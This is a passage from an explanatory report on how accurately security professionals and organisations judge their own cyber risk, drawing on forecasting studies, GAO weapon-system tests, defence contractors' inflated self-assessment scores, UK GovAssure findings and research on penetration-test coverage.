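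The same is true of the tournament's probability scores, which give 0 for always saying 50% and 1 for perfect certainty in the right answer. The crowd's median forecast averaged 0.43, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records averaged 0.64. A person who put 90% on "no" every time would have scored

(30 × (1 + log₂ 0.9) + (1 + log₂ 0.1)) / 31 ≈ 0.75

on those 31 questions. (The comparison is slightly loose, because the tournament's averages included one extra question and covered forecasts made at different times.) Nobody knew beforehand that almost every answer would be no. Still, people were apparently too ready to expect dramatic attacks, so overconfidence about security doesn't always take the form of reassurance. A professional can overestimate how often attacks happen in the world and still underestimate how easily one would succeed against her own firm.

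Brooks and colleagues had no control group of security experts, and they recommend that future tournaments recruit one. Chenette compared security professionals with other IT workers in his master's thesis, *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, using 20 surveys that collected predictions in various formats. He concluded that he could not support the claim that the professionals' judgments were distinct. This finding doesn't show how accurate either group was, but it weakens the case for giving more weight to a prediction merely because a security professional made it.

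### When professionals disagree about the same case

De Wit and colleagues surveyed 166 people who work in physical security or cybersecurity. About 68% said they felt confident in their estimates of likelihood always or most of the time. 35% said they knew the exact likelihood of security events always or most of the time, although exact knowledge of future attacks is hardly possible. A third of respondents said they seldom or never had exact information but still felt confident at least half the time.

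More experienced respondents felt confident more often and wanted extra information less, while more educated respondents felt confident less often. Security training made no significant difference. These relationships were weak, and Likert-type answers such as "most of the time" don't measure how often anyone was right. Together with the 2014 surveys, though, the results suggest that experience may increase professionals' confidence without improving their calibration as much.

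The respondents also imagined running security at a pharmaceutical company and estimated the chance that someone would steal its intellectual property in the coming year. Ninety people read the same short description, and their estimates ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 57% and a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The middle half of the estimates fell between 32.5% and 80%.

This much disagreement limits how accurate the group could have been, even though the company was imaginary. Its average Brier score would have been

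- (1 − 0.571)² + 0.263² ≈ 0.25 if the theft happens;
- 0.571² + 0.263² ≈ 0.40 if it doesn't.

The first term in each line comes from the average answer, and the second comes from the spread around it. So, whatever the outcome, the typical respondent would have scored no better than someone who said 50%, and perhaps much worse. Averaging the answers before scoring would remove the second term, which is one reason to consult several experts. The respondents have a partial excuse, because the description said almost nothing about the company's defences. One may have pictured a well-protected multinational and another a small laboratory, and both could have been right about the company they had in mind.

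A second experiment showed a clearer error. Other respondents read a longer question about the same company. In the cybersecurity version, it asked about a successful theft by suspected Chinese groups that targeted COVID-19 research and used deceptive emails aimed at particular people. Every such theft is also a theft of intellectual property, so the longer description can't be more likely than the short one. Yet the average estimate was 70% for the longer description, compared with 57% for the short one. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Details make an event easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for a higher probability.

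The effect was not clear in a second pair of descriptions, where the averages were 56% and 58%. These descriptions were about ransomware for the cybersecurity respondents and drug trafficking for the others. De Wit and colleagues suggest that one of the two groups may have tended to give higher numbers throughout. After correcting for that, they find that the details added about seven points in both cases. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out others, such as people anchoring on their first answer.

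When both options appeared side by side, 75% of respondents still thought that an attack by organised criminals seeking COVID-19 research was more likely than an attack by organised criminals. Among cybersecurity professionals, 82% thought so. Some may have taken the shorter option to mean criminals who were after something else, which would make their answer reasonable. But risk assessments often contain vivid scenarios, and a security chief who has read five pages about one kind of attack could easily overestimate its probability and neglect duller ones.

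#### Confidence in rating software flaws

Professionals also disagree when the task is narrower and they have written instructions. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, gave 73 people 90 minutes to rate the severity of 30 software flaws. Thirty-five were computer science students without security training, 19 were students with several years of it, and 19 were security professionals with a median of six years' experience. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard that breaks severity into components, such as how complicated an attack is and whether it requires a user to click on something. None had used this version of the system before.

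The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the rating given by the expert group responsible for the standard. For some components, 30% to 60% of answers were wrong, mostly by one step on the scale. People with security knowledge, from either study or work, made clearly fewer mistakes than those without it. The professionals were no more accurate than the security students except in judging whether an attack needed a user's help.

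Participants also said whether they were confident in each assessment. The untrained students were confident in about 26% of theirs, the security students in about 51% and the professionals in about 48%, so the groups that did better were also more confident. Within the groups, confident participants had 29% lower odds of misjudging how much secret information an attacker could obtain, and 36% lower odds of misjudging how much data an attacker could alter. But their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they correctly judged the attack's complexity or the privileges an attacker would need. Those two judgments are closer to what a defender must get right when claiming that a system resists attack.

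Among the thirteen professionals who described their backgrounds in more detail, those who rated themselves above novice in attack techniques had less than half the novices' odds of error on two components: how complicated an attack was and how remotely someone could launch it. This fits Schneier's advice to ask people who vouch for a system what they have broken, but thirteen people's ratings of their own knowledge are weak evidence for it.

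The study doesn't compare anyone's ratings with real attacks, so a participant who disagreed with the expert group could, in principle, have been a better judge of what attackers would do. Allodi and colleagues note that these severity scores only roughly approximate risk, because they leave out the organisation that uses the software and whether an attack tool already exists.

### Overconfidence and two minutes of training

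A much larger body of scored judgments comes from national security. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Most questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some asked for forecasts, which Friedman scored later.

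Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

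Before they began, Friedman also told some officials in a short written explanation that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed them a graph of the errors, and explained that nearly everyone would have scored better with less extreme numbers. The officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who hadn't read it, and 91% of the improvement came from their greater caution.

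This small gain took little effort, and it supports Hubbard and Seiersen's view that people can learn to state better probabilities. The trained officials closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained group and a person who always says 50%, but they still did worse than that person. Since Friedman surveyed each group only once, we don't know whether the effect lasted even a month. Longer courses have helped in other studies he cites, including an hour of online training for volunteer forecasters and six instructional videos for intelligence analysts.

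In another experiment, he asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, because people tended to favour whichever statement they were shown. A board that asks how likely its defences are to hold may therefore get a more comforting answer than one that asks how likely they are to fail. It could ask some members of the security team the first question and others the second, then check whether the average answers add up to about 100%.

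Officials' quick answers to survey questions about world affairs may be a poor guide to how security teams judge their own networks after months of work. The survey questions may also have been unusually hard, and hard questions tend to make people look more overconfident. Friedman notes that when Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made in their work, they found the analysts underconfident. Friedman suggests that an organisation's procedures may reduce its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. If so, an estimate that a security team has debated deserves more trust than its manager's first guess. But procedures could also increase overconfidence if junior staff learn that pessimism is unwelcome.

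### From individual judgments to firms' breaches

Studies of whole organisations usually compare what an organisation says about itself, or what outsiders can measure about it, with later incidents. They rarely ask for probabilities. This approach is less artificial than a survey, but undetected breaches are again a problem.

Suppose 10 of 100 well-defended firms are breached in a year and 8 of them detect and report it, while 20 of 100 poorly defended firms are breached and only 6 detect and report it. A researcher who counted reports would conclude that good defences slightly increase the risk. Attackers' choice of targets can create the same false impression. A bank may spend heavily on security because thieves keep attacking it, and still suffer more breaches than a furniture shop that spends nothing. Comparing similar banks helps correct for attackers' choice of targets, but not for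 undetected breaches.

Kwon and Johnson studied American hospitals, which could receive government payments for adopting electronic records if they attested that they met certain standards, including some for security. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term than similar hospitals, but the improvement did not continue into the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and then fell. One possible explanation for the rise is that the hospitals had started looking for accidents that they used to miss. Attestation therefore gave some information about breaches, but it would be hard to turn a hospital's statement into a probability of a breach.

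Outsiders can predict some incidents without asking the organisation anything. In 2015, Liu and colleagues trained a program on 258 features measured over the internet, including badly configured servers and spam sent from an organisation's network. It flagged about 90% of organisations that went on to have a publicly reported incident and about 10% of the others.

The program is good at separating organisations that have incidents from those that don't, but it is less useful for judging a single firm. If 20 organisations in every 1,000 have a reported incident, it will flag 18 of them along with 98 that have none, so only about 16% of its warnings will be right. Its measured accuracy also depends on which incidents became public. It is still a useful benchmark for defenders' own judgment. A security chief who knows about her muted alarms and unpatched machines should do better than a program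 that uses only data visible from outside the network, but researchers have not yet compared the two.

Insurers are well placed to test what firms say about themselves, because they collect security questionnaires before a policy starts and claims afterwards. However, applicants have a financial reason to give flattering answers, insurers may turn away those who give bad ones, and firms don't claim for breaches they never notice or losses too small to be covered. Luck could also explain why only one of two insured firms with the same answers later makes a claim. Finally, questionnaires usually ask whether a firm has a certain protection, and a firm can answer that correctly while being wrong about whether the protection would stop an attack.

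In a typical survey published by a company that sells security training or testing, most managers say they are confident that their firm could handle an attack, but teams then perform badly in a simulated crisis. The gap is not a sound measure of overconfidence. "Confident" isn't a probability, so it can't be compared exactly with an exercise score. The managers and the people in the exercise may come from different firms. The seller also chooses how hard the exercise is and gains customers if the results are alarming. These surveys would be much better evidence if each team predicted its score beforehand and the seller published every prediction beside the result.

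The missing study of security chiefs would be difficult but possible. One firm might need centuries without a breach to show that its yearly risk is below 1%, but researchers can pool firms. If 500 security chiefs each put their own firm's risk at 2% a year, and they are right, about ten firms will be breached that year, and rarely more than 17. Twenty-five breaches in one year would be strong evidence of overconfidence, unless many of them came from one flaw in shared software. Undetected breaches would hide some overconfidence, so a finding that the chiefs were overconfident would be more convincing than a finding that they were accurate.

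## What inspectors find when they check organisations' own scores

Outsiders sometimes inspect or attack systems whose security an organisation has already rated itself. They have done this with American weapon systems, companies that supply the American armed forces and British government departments, and mostly found weaker security than the owners had believed or reported. The usual size of the gap is harder to estimate, because few organisations publish both their own rating and the outsider's, and the worst mismatches tend to come out through lawsuits.

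### American weapon systems

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO auditors read the reports of military test teams that had attacked weapons under development between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials at nine of the offices that manage weapons programmes.

Nearly all the major programmes the teams tested had weaknesses that could have made a mission fail. Two testers needed an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems contained commercial or free software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

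A test official told GAO that the time a team takes to break in is a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy can spend months on a target and won't care whether a password takes hours or days to break. But the times do show that the break-ins took little effort, and the teams used only basic to moderately advanced techniques.

The people operating the systems often didn't notice intrusions, so they could truthfully have said they knew of none. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately conspicuous. When a team rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators weren't suspicious, because unexplained crashes were normal. Elsewhere the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red and people had stopped looking at it.

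Some programme offices already knew about the flaws that let the testers in. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses listed in an earlier assessment. Officials blamed the contractor, saying they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had carried it out. A manager who wrongly assumes that her staff or suppliers have made the repairs she ordered will overrate the system, even if she has read every test report.

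Many of the officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Officials at one agency could not point to any test results and instead listed their security controls (protective measures such as firewalls and password rules). The tests showed that such a list is weak evidence. One system had a standard control that limited users to the functions their jobs required, but it sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password and log in with them. Other officials told GAO that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that penetration tests are a better guide.

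If "nearly all" means 95%, we can estimate how badly a confident official would have done. Suppose she gave her system an 80% chance of having no mission-critical weakness. Her expected Brier score would have been

0.95 × 0.8² + 0.05 × 0.2² ≈ 0.61

which is far worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50%.

That calculation assumes the official's system is typical of those tested, which GAO's evidence doesn't fully support. The auditors chose the nine offices deliberately, not at random. For secrecy, they don't reveal which offices they visited or which test reports they read, so nobody can compare an official's confidence with the result for the same weapon. Some programmes did better than others, and one system kept out remote attackers, though not insiders or people who could physically reach it, such as visitors touring a ship. The weapons were also still in development, so their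 makers had time to repair them. On the other hand, the testers had much less time than a real enemy would, and some officials who had seen bad results dismissed them as unrealistic, partly because the testers had received inside information. With so few clean results, it is hard to see how most of the confident officials could have been right unless the untested systems were much better than the tested ones, which GAO found no reason to assume.

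Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reported that selected programmes had carried out or planned more security testing during development than earlier ones. But three of the five programmes whose documents GAO reviewed had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, and some later added only vague ones. GAO also found contracts with no criteria for accepting the work or no way of verifying it. An office that hasn't specified what its weapon must withstand isn't in a good position to judge whether the weapon withstands it. The Army published new guidance in 2022, but the Navy was still drafting its own in March 2024.

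### Scores that defence contractors give themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense (DoD), according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Those that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, must apply 110 security controls from the NIST standard SP 800-171. The controls cover, for example, who can log in, how the company monitors its systems and what it does after an incident.

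A company with all 110 controls in place scores 110. It loses points for each missing control, and more for the important ones, so a company with none scores −203. A company that lacked half of the controls, with average deductions, would score about −47, so a negative score doesn't mean that a company has no security. For years contractors only had to assess themselves and enter the result in a government database.

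In January 2021 MORSECORP, which works for the US Army and Air Force, entered a score of 104. The company's own consultant later found that as of July 2022 it had only 22% of the controls in place and a true score of −142. MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly bill the government on false grounds. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the company admitted these facts about its scores.

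The two scores are even further apart than they look. A company loses at least one point for each missing control, so one that scores 104 can lack at most six. The consultant counted about 86 missing at MORSECORP.

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* reports that government assessors scored it −170 in 2024. The company had received more than $682,000 under two Navy contracts, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the government's claims. The Justice Department alleges in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* that LOGZONE knowingly failed to meet cybersecurity requirements, but there has been no determination of liability.

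| Company | Date | Score | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | January 2021 | 104 | The company |
| MORSECORP | July 2022 | −142 | A consultant it hired |
| MORSECORP | June 2023 | 57 | An outside assessor |
| MORSECORP | October 2023 | 82 | An outside assessor |
| MORSECORP | May 2024 | 110 | An outside assessor |
| LOGZONE | October 2021 | 110 | The company |
| LOGZONE | February 2024 | −170 | Government assessors |

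The consultant's score came 18 months after MORSECORP's own, and the government's came 28 months after LOGZONE's. Some controls may have lapsed in the meantime, but it seems unlikely that either company installed nearly everything on the list and then dismantled most of it. A low score can also go out of date quickly, as MORSECORP's rose from −142 to perfect in 22 months.

#### The 2019 audit and the certification programme

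Inspectors had found problems at contractors before these cases. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out, mostly because they did not hold the relevant information on their own networks or their contracts had expired. The other nine all had deficiencies, such as weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and known flaws left unfixed.

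If the auditors had chosen those nine contractors at random, the calculation used earlier for breach-free years would show, with 95% confidence, that at least 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 72% of contractors had deficiencies. But they did not choose at random, and one deficiency out of 110 controls may be minor. The audit is better evidence about the Pentagon, whose contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contractors held sensitive information.

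The Pentagon responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme. According to GAO, companies with the least sensitive information would continue to assess themselves. Most of those with sensitive defence information would need an assessment by an accredited outside firm every three years, and government assessors would inspect the companies with the most critical information. Self-assessments under the programme began in November 2025, and outside assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026.

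On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, but kept the self-assessments, according to Defense One's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove the outside assessments from their contracts and could require only self-assessments.

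The Pentagon's objections concerned cost and capacity. *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026), an article by Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said more than 100,000 businesses still needed an outside assessment and only about 100 assessors were available. To assess each business once every three years, each assessor would have to complete more than 330 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. The department had estimated that one assessment cycle would cost a small company nearly $105,000. For LOGZONE, that would have been about 15% of the total it earned from its two Navy contracts.

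Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that some outside checks will continue, with the government itself assessing selected contractors. More than half of the about 1,100 organisations that answered the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause. The assessment firms, which stand to lose business, asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and Davies acknowledged that the department still had to resolve this. The review ended in September. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems.

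#### Rising scores and falling confidence

Contractors themselves have become less sure of their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors that Merrill Research conducted for CyberSheath, another seller of compliance services. The average self-assessed score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, but the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

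Merrill conducted the survey in May, two months before the suspension, when the contractors still expected outside assessors to start checking them in November. Perhaps the approaching inspections led them to examine their own evidence more closely. If so, their lower confidence may be an improvement, because contractors who had been too sure of their scores were becoming less sure. The mix of companies that answered may also have changed from year to year. Nobody inspected the respondents, so the survey can't show whether the 18-point rise came from better security or more generous self-scoring.

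Being confident that a score is accurate is also different from being confident that a system is secure. An honest manager may be quite certain that her company's low score, such as −50, is correct.

### British government departments

The British government relied for years on departments' own ratings of their security. In 2018 the Government Security Group, the part of the Cabinet Office that sets security standards for departments, introduced minimum measures. Departments rated themselves against these each year, without independent checks. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that the group used these ratings to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum in 2022. Although this estimate was low, the auditors found the data too limited and subjective to give a good picture of how well departments or particular systems would withstand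 an attack.

In April 2023 the group introduced a scheme called GovAssure. A department first describes its work and the threats it faces, then chooses which critical systems to assess. It rates each system against a target level agreed with the group and supplies evidence. An independent assessor then reviews the rating and recommends improvements. Under UK Government Security's *Stage 4*, the official guidance for this review, assessors judge where the department stands on each of 39 outcomes.

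Thirty-five organisations took part in the first year and rated 72 systems, and assessors reviewed 58 of them. Departments had "largely overestimated" their resilience, and those with less developed security overestimated it most. The assessors found low standards across government in basics such as knowing what equipment a department owns, monitoring it for attacks and planning a response. In April 2024 the group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

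This is the best of the three bodies of evidence for comparing the two judgments, because the department and the assessors rated the same systems against the same list within a short period. However, the National Audit Office doesn't give the size of the gap between their ratings. Assessors may have marked a department down for not supplying evidence of a protection it had. But they also saw the department's rating before giving their own, which may have drawn them towards it and made the gap look smaller.

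The larger errors among weaker departments matter because they make self-ratings less useful for deciding which departments need help. Suppose three departments deserve 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 but give themselves 65, 72 and 82. The order is still right, but the gap between the weakest and strongest has shrunk from 40 points to 17, so one slightly more generous self-rating could easily change the order. If every department instead overestimated itself by 15 points, the government could correct the scores by subtracting 15 from each.

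Part of this pattern could come from uneven assessment rather than real differences between departments. If an assessor is unusually harsh with one department, it will look both weak and overconfident, even if it rated itself accurately. Measuring this effect would require the individual pairs of ratings or a second assessor's opinion.

GovAssure also left out the oldest systems, which are often especially easy to attack, since many of its recommended measures don't apply to them. By March 2024 departments had identified at least 228 such systems. The government still relies most heavily on departments' own judgment for these systems, because its knowledge of them comes from risk assessments that the departments wrote themselves, with little detail on security.

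In March 2025 Vincent Devine, the UK government's chief security officer, told a parliamentary committee that "we were probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment". Computer Weekly's *UK government under-prepared for catastrophic cyber attack, hears PAC* reports that he also thought the government had been too slow to recognise the risk, probably because it had not yet suffered incidents that would have made the danger clear. His explanation is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's point about feedback, because years without a serious incident had given departments little reason to doubt their ratings.

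According to iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value*, the auditor-general of New South Wales, Australia, also found that agencies tended to rate their own security too highly and that some could not support all their ratings with evidence. The state's cybersecurity office had the power to audit the ratings but had not used it. A separate audit found that agencies rated themselves in different ways, so two equally secure agencies might have reported different scores.

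### Error and dishonesty

A score that is too high may be a lie or an honest mistake, and it misleads the person relying on it either way. Fines can discourage lying, but they do little to correct a manager who sincerely believes a control is working. An outside inspection can catch both lies and mistakes.

The British results look mostly like honest error. Departments knew that assessors would review many of their ratings, so they had little to gain from an exaggeration that the assessors would probably discover within months. A few may have hoped that the assessor would let a generous rating pass. If people overestimate their security even when they expect a check, they probably also do so without one.

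Contractors have a stronger motive to exaggerate, because their income may depend on the score. They can also make honest mistakes more easily than the lawsuits might suggest. A company has to know which information is sensitive before it can decide which computers the 110 controls apply to, so if sensitive documents are unmarked, it could leave a whole network out of its assessment in good faith. In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that officials did not always mark sensitive documents or tell contractors what kind of information they were receiving. Harper reports that contractors were still complaining about inconsistent marking in 2026.

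MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the government's database for almost eleven months after the consultant reported −142, and confusion about marking does not excuse that delay. The 104 may have begun as a mistake, although the Justice Department alleged that the company knew it was too high. No court has decided what LOGZONE knew, and a settlement is weak evidence of that, since an innocent company may also settle to avoid a long trial.

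Some cases fall between lying and honest error. A manager may tick 110 boxes without checking because she expects bad news. She doesn't know that her answers are false, but the False Claims Act treats reckless disregard of the truth as a form of knowledge, so it covers managers like her as well as outright liars.

The earlier argument about incentives implies that inspectors will give lower scores than owners, especially where a contract depends on the result. Inspectors did score contractors lower than the contractors scored themselves, but the same was true of British departments, which were not competing for contracts. So money can't be the whole explanation. Without figures for the typical gap in either group, we can't tell how much money adds to the gap.

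### Why lawsuits exaggerate the typical gap

LOGZONE's two scores were 280 points apart on a 313-point scale. The cases that become public are not a fair sample, so other contractors' scores may be off by far less.

Imagine 1,000 contractors. Nine hundred overstate their score by 10 points, 90 overstate it by 60, and 10 overstate it by 250. The average overstatement is

(900 × 10 + 90 × 60 + 10 × 250) / 1,000 ≈ 17 points.

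If prosecutors pursue only the ten worst, anyone who learns about contractors from press releases will think that the usual overstatement is 250.

Prosecutors have good reasons to choose such cases. They have to show that the company acted knowingly, which is easier when it claimed a perfect score and had almost no controls in place. A company that was wrong about four controls can plausibly say it misread the standard. The government can also recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty, which gives prosecutors more reason to spend time on large frauds.

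Whistleblowers make the sample more extreme, because employees are more likely to risk their careers over a blatant falsehood than over a disputed password rule. The person who reported MORSECORP received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement, according to Alston & Bird. Bright Defense reports that a former employee also started the case that Honeywell Aerospace settled in September 2026 for about $2 million, again without a finding of liability. Lawsuits can reveal errors in only one direction, because nobody sues a company for giving itself a score that is too low.

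The cases prove that a company can score itself near 110 when its real score is near the bottom of the scale, and that the wrong score can stand for years before anyone corrects it. They don't show how often this happens. To find out, the government could inspect a random sample of contractors and publish each company's own score beside the inspector's, without naming the companies. A few hundred inspections would give a good estimate of the typical gap and would cost much less than certifying 100,000 companies. The government's continuing assessments could provide this estimate if officials chose the companies at random, but if they pick companies they already suspect, the results will be as unrepresentative as the lawsuits.

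### Why failing a control list differs from being breached

In the weapon tests, testers took control of real systems. The contractor scores and British ratings only compare a system with a checklist, and a system can score badly without anyone having broken into it. The Justice Department warned that LOGZONE's missing controls could lead to a serious theft of information, but did not allege in its announcement that one took place.

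Items on a list also matter in different ways. The deficiencies that the DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2019 included weak passwords, which can let an attacker in, and a failure to review activity reports, which makes an intruder harder to notice. They also included a failure to document past incidents, which mostly makes it harder to learn from them. A total score adds these together, so two companies with the same score may differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

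Inspectors sometimes disagree about what should be on the list. The same auditors wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity. The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer refused, arguing that federal rules did not allow it to impose those requirements. A company that locked its accounts after 30 minutes would have failed the auditors' standard without necessarily breaking the rules it had agreed to. The extra 15 minutes would rarely determine whether a spy got in.

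A good score can also mislead. Davies told a conference in September 2026 that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment captures only one moment. According to Harper, she also complained that the certification programme is all about protecting data and contains nothing on making a production line resilient to attack. A factory could therefore score 110 even if an attacker could stop its machines.

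Low scores are still a reason to worry. Many of the listed controls block common attack methods, and GAO's test teams got into weapons through the kind of default passwords and unrepaired flaws that a competent inspector would have marked down. But without records of later breaches, we can't tell how much more often a company scoring −170 is breached than one scoring 110. The 2019 audit counted 248 security incidents at 126 contractors in just over three years, including stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as attacks. Those incidents can't be turned into a breach rate because the Pentagon did not know how many contractors held its sensitive information.

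## How much penetration tests find and miss

When a penetration test finds nothing, the system may be well protected, or the testers may have run out of time. To judge which is more likely, the owner needs some idea of the test's coverage, the share of exploitable weaknesses it finds.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a flaw takes m hours of testing to find on average, and that testers are as likely to find it in one hour as in any other. The chance that they find it within T hours is

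1 − e^(−T/m)

Two testers who work for a week spend 80 hours between them. If a system has ten flaws that each take 1,000 hours on average to find, the testers have a 7.7% chance of finding any particular flaw and a 45% chance of missing all ten, in which case the owner receives a clean report. An equally skilled attacker who worked on the system for a year, or about 2,000 hours, would almost certainly find at least one.

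A clean report is still some evidence that a system is secure. If half of all similar systems have ten such flaws and the other half have none, a week of testing that finds nothing lowers the chance that a system is flawed from 50% to 31%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 294 hours of testing. But few owners know how long their flaws take to find, and testers usually have much less time than a serious enemy, as GAO noted of the teams that attacked American weapons.

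Austin and Williams studied medical-records software in 2011. One expert spent 15 hours attacking a program called Tolven and found nothing, according to *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the study on a larger system. An automated attack tool found 22 flaws in Tolven. Some of those may have been the same flaw counted more than once, but the expert had clearly missed some.

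### When several people examine the same software

Coverage is easiest to measure when the flaws are already known. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may come from a careful reviewer or from one who reports everything that looks odd.

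That none of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws puts a rough limit on how many a typical reviewer found. If every reviewer had the same chance q of noticing each flaw, the chance that nobody would find all seven is (1 − q⁷)³⁰, which falls below 5% once q exceeds about 71%. So the typical reviewer probably found less than 71% of the flaws, unless one of the seven was much harder to notice than the rest.

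Telling people that code contains a flaw helps only some of them find it. In another experiment, 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after being told it existed, but 60 still couldn't. Real testers don't get that warning, and a client who expects a clean report may give them the impression that there is nothing to find.

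Different methods also find different flaws. Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, studied nine versions of the same small dating-style website, each written by a different professional team in 30 hours. Finifter spent between 99 and 256 minutes reading the code of each version and found 71 flaws in total. A commercial tool that attacked the running websites found 39. Only 19 flaws were on both lists, so the two methods found 91 in all.

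The 20 flaws that the tool found and Finifter missed help explain why a knowledgeable reviewer misses things. Eight were similar to others he had found in the same program, so he knew what to look for but overlooked them. Another eight were in ready-made code that the teams had taken from elsewhere, which he had not reviewed. He may have lacked the skill or knowledge to spot the remaining four, so more training might have helped him find those.

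#### Four methods on one large system

Elder and colleagues compared four methods on a much bigger program, OpenMRS, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code used by clinics around the world. In scripted manual testing, people wrote 131 test cases from a security standard and carried them out. In exploratory testing, 62 graduate students each attacked the system for three hours in whatever way they liked. The other two methods used automated tools, two that attacked the running system and two that scanned its source code for suspicious patterns.

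| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Source-code scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| All four together | 1,033 | 329 | – |

About 97% of the flaws were each found by only one method. The scanners found by far the most, but Elder and colleagues counted a warning as a flaw if it could lead to a breach, even if nobody had shown how. They classed most of the scanners' findings as less severe, and the students found more severe flaws than the scanners did. Scanning alone would have missed nearly everything the students found.

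Most of the students had done little security work before the course, so professionals might have found more in three hours. But a company would normally hire far fewer than 62 people, and together the students spent 186 hours. It isn't clear whether a typical professional test would have covered more or less of the system.

The earlier studies of medical software also found little overlap between the flaws that different techniques found. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* added a third program to the two that Austin and Williams had tested in 2011. It found that scripted manual tests were best at finding design flaws, such as a page that doesn't require a login, while scanners found the most coding errors. A clean scan is weak evidence that the design is sound, because scanners mostly look for mistakes in how programmers carried out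 the design.

The studies disagree about which method is most efficient, partly because they count flaws differently. In the older work, the attack tool found up to 71 flaws per hour, while students using such tools in the newer study reported about 0.55 per hour. Elder and colleagues counted two findings as one flaw if a single repair would remove both, which reduced 787 correct alerts from the attack tools to 23 flaws. A company that receives hundreds of alerts could easily conclude that the testing was thorough when it had found only a couple of dozen separate flaws.

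Using more methods is an obvious remedy, but it takes time and money. In her 2024 dissertation, Elder concludes that applying more techniques can improve the results but that practitioners often consider a lower baseline sufficient. That baseline may be enough for a system that guards little of value, but a clean result from it is not evidence that the system lacks flaws that only the omitted methods find.

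### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many flaws a system has. But if two testers work separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of those appear in a second catch.

Suppose tester A finds 12 flaws and tester B finds 10, of which 4 are also on A's list. B has found a third of A's flaws. If B is equally good at finding the others, B's 10 flaws are about a third of the total, so the total is about 30. In general,

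estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings

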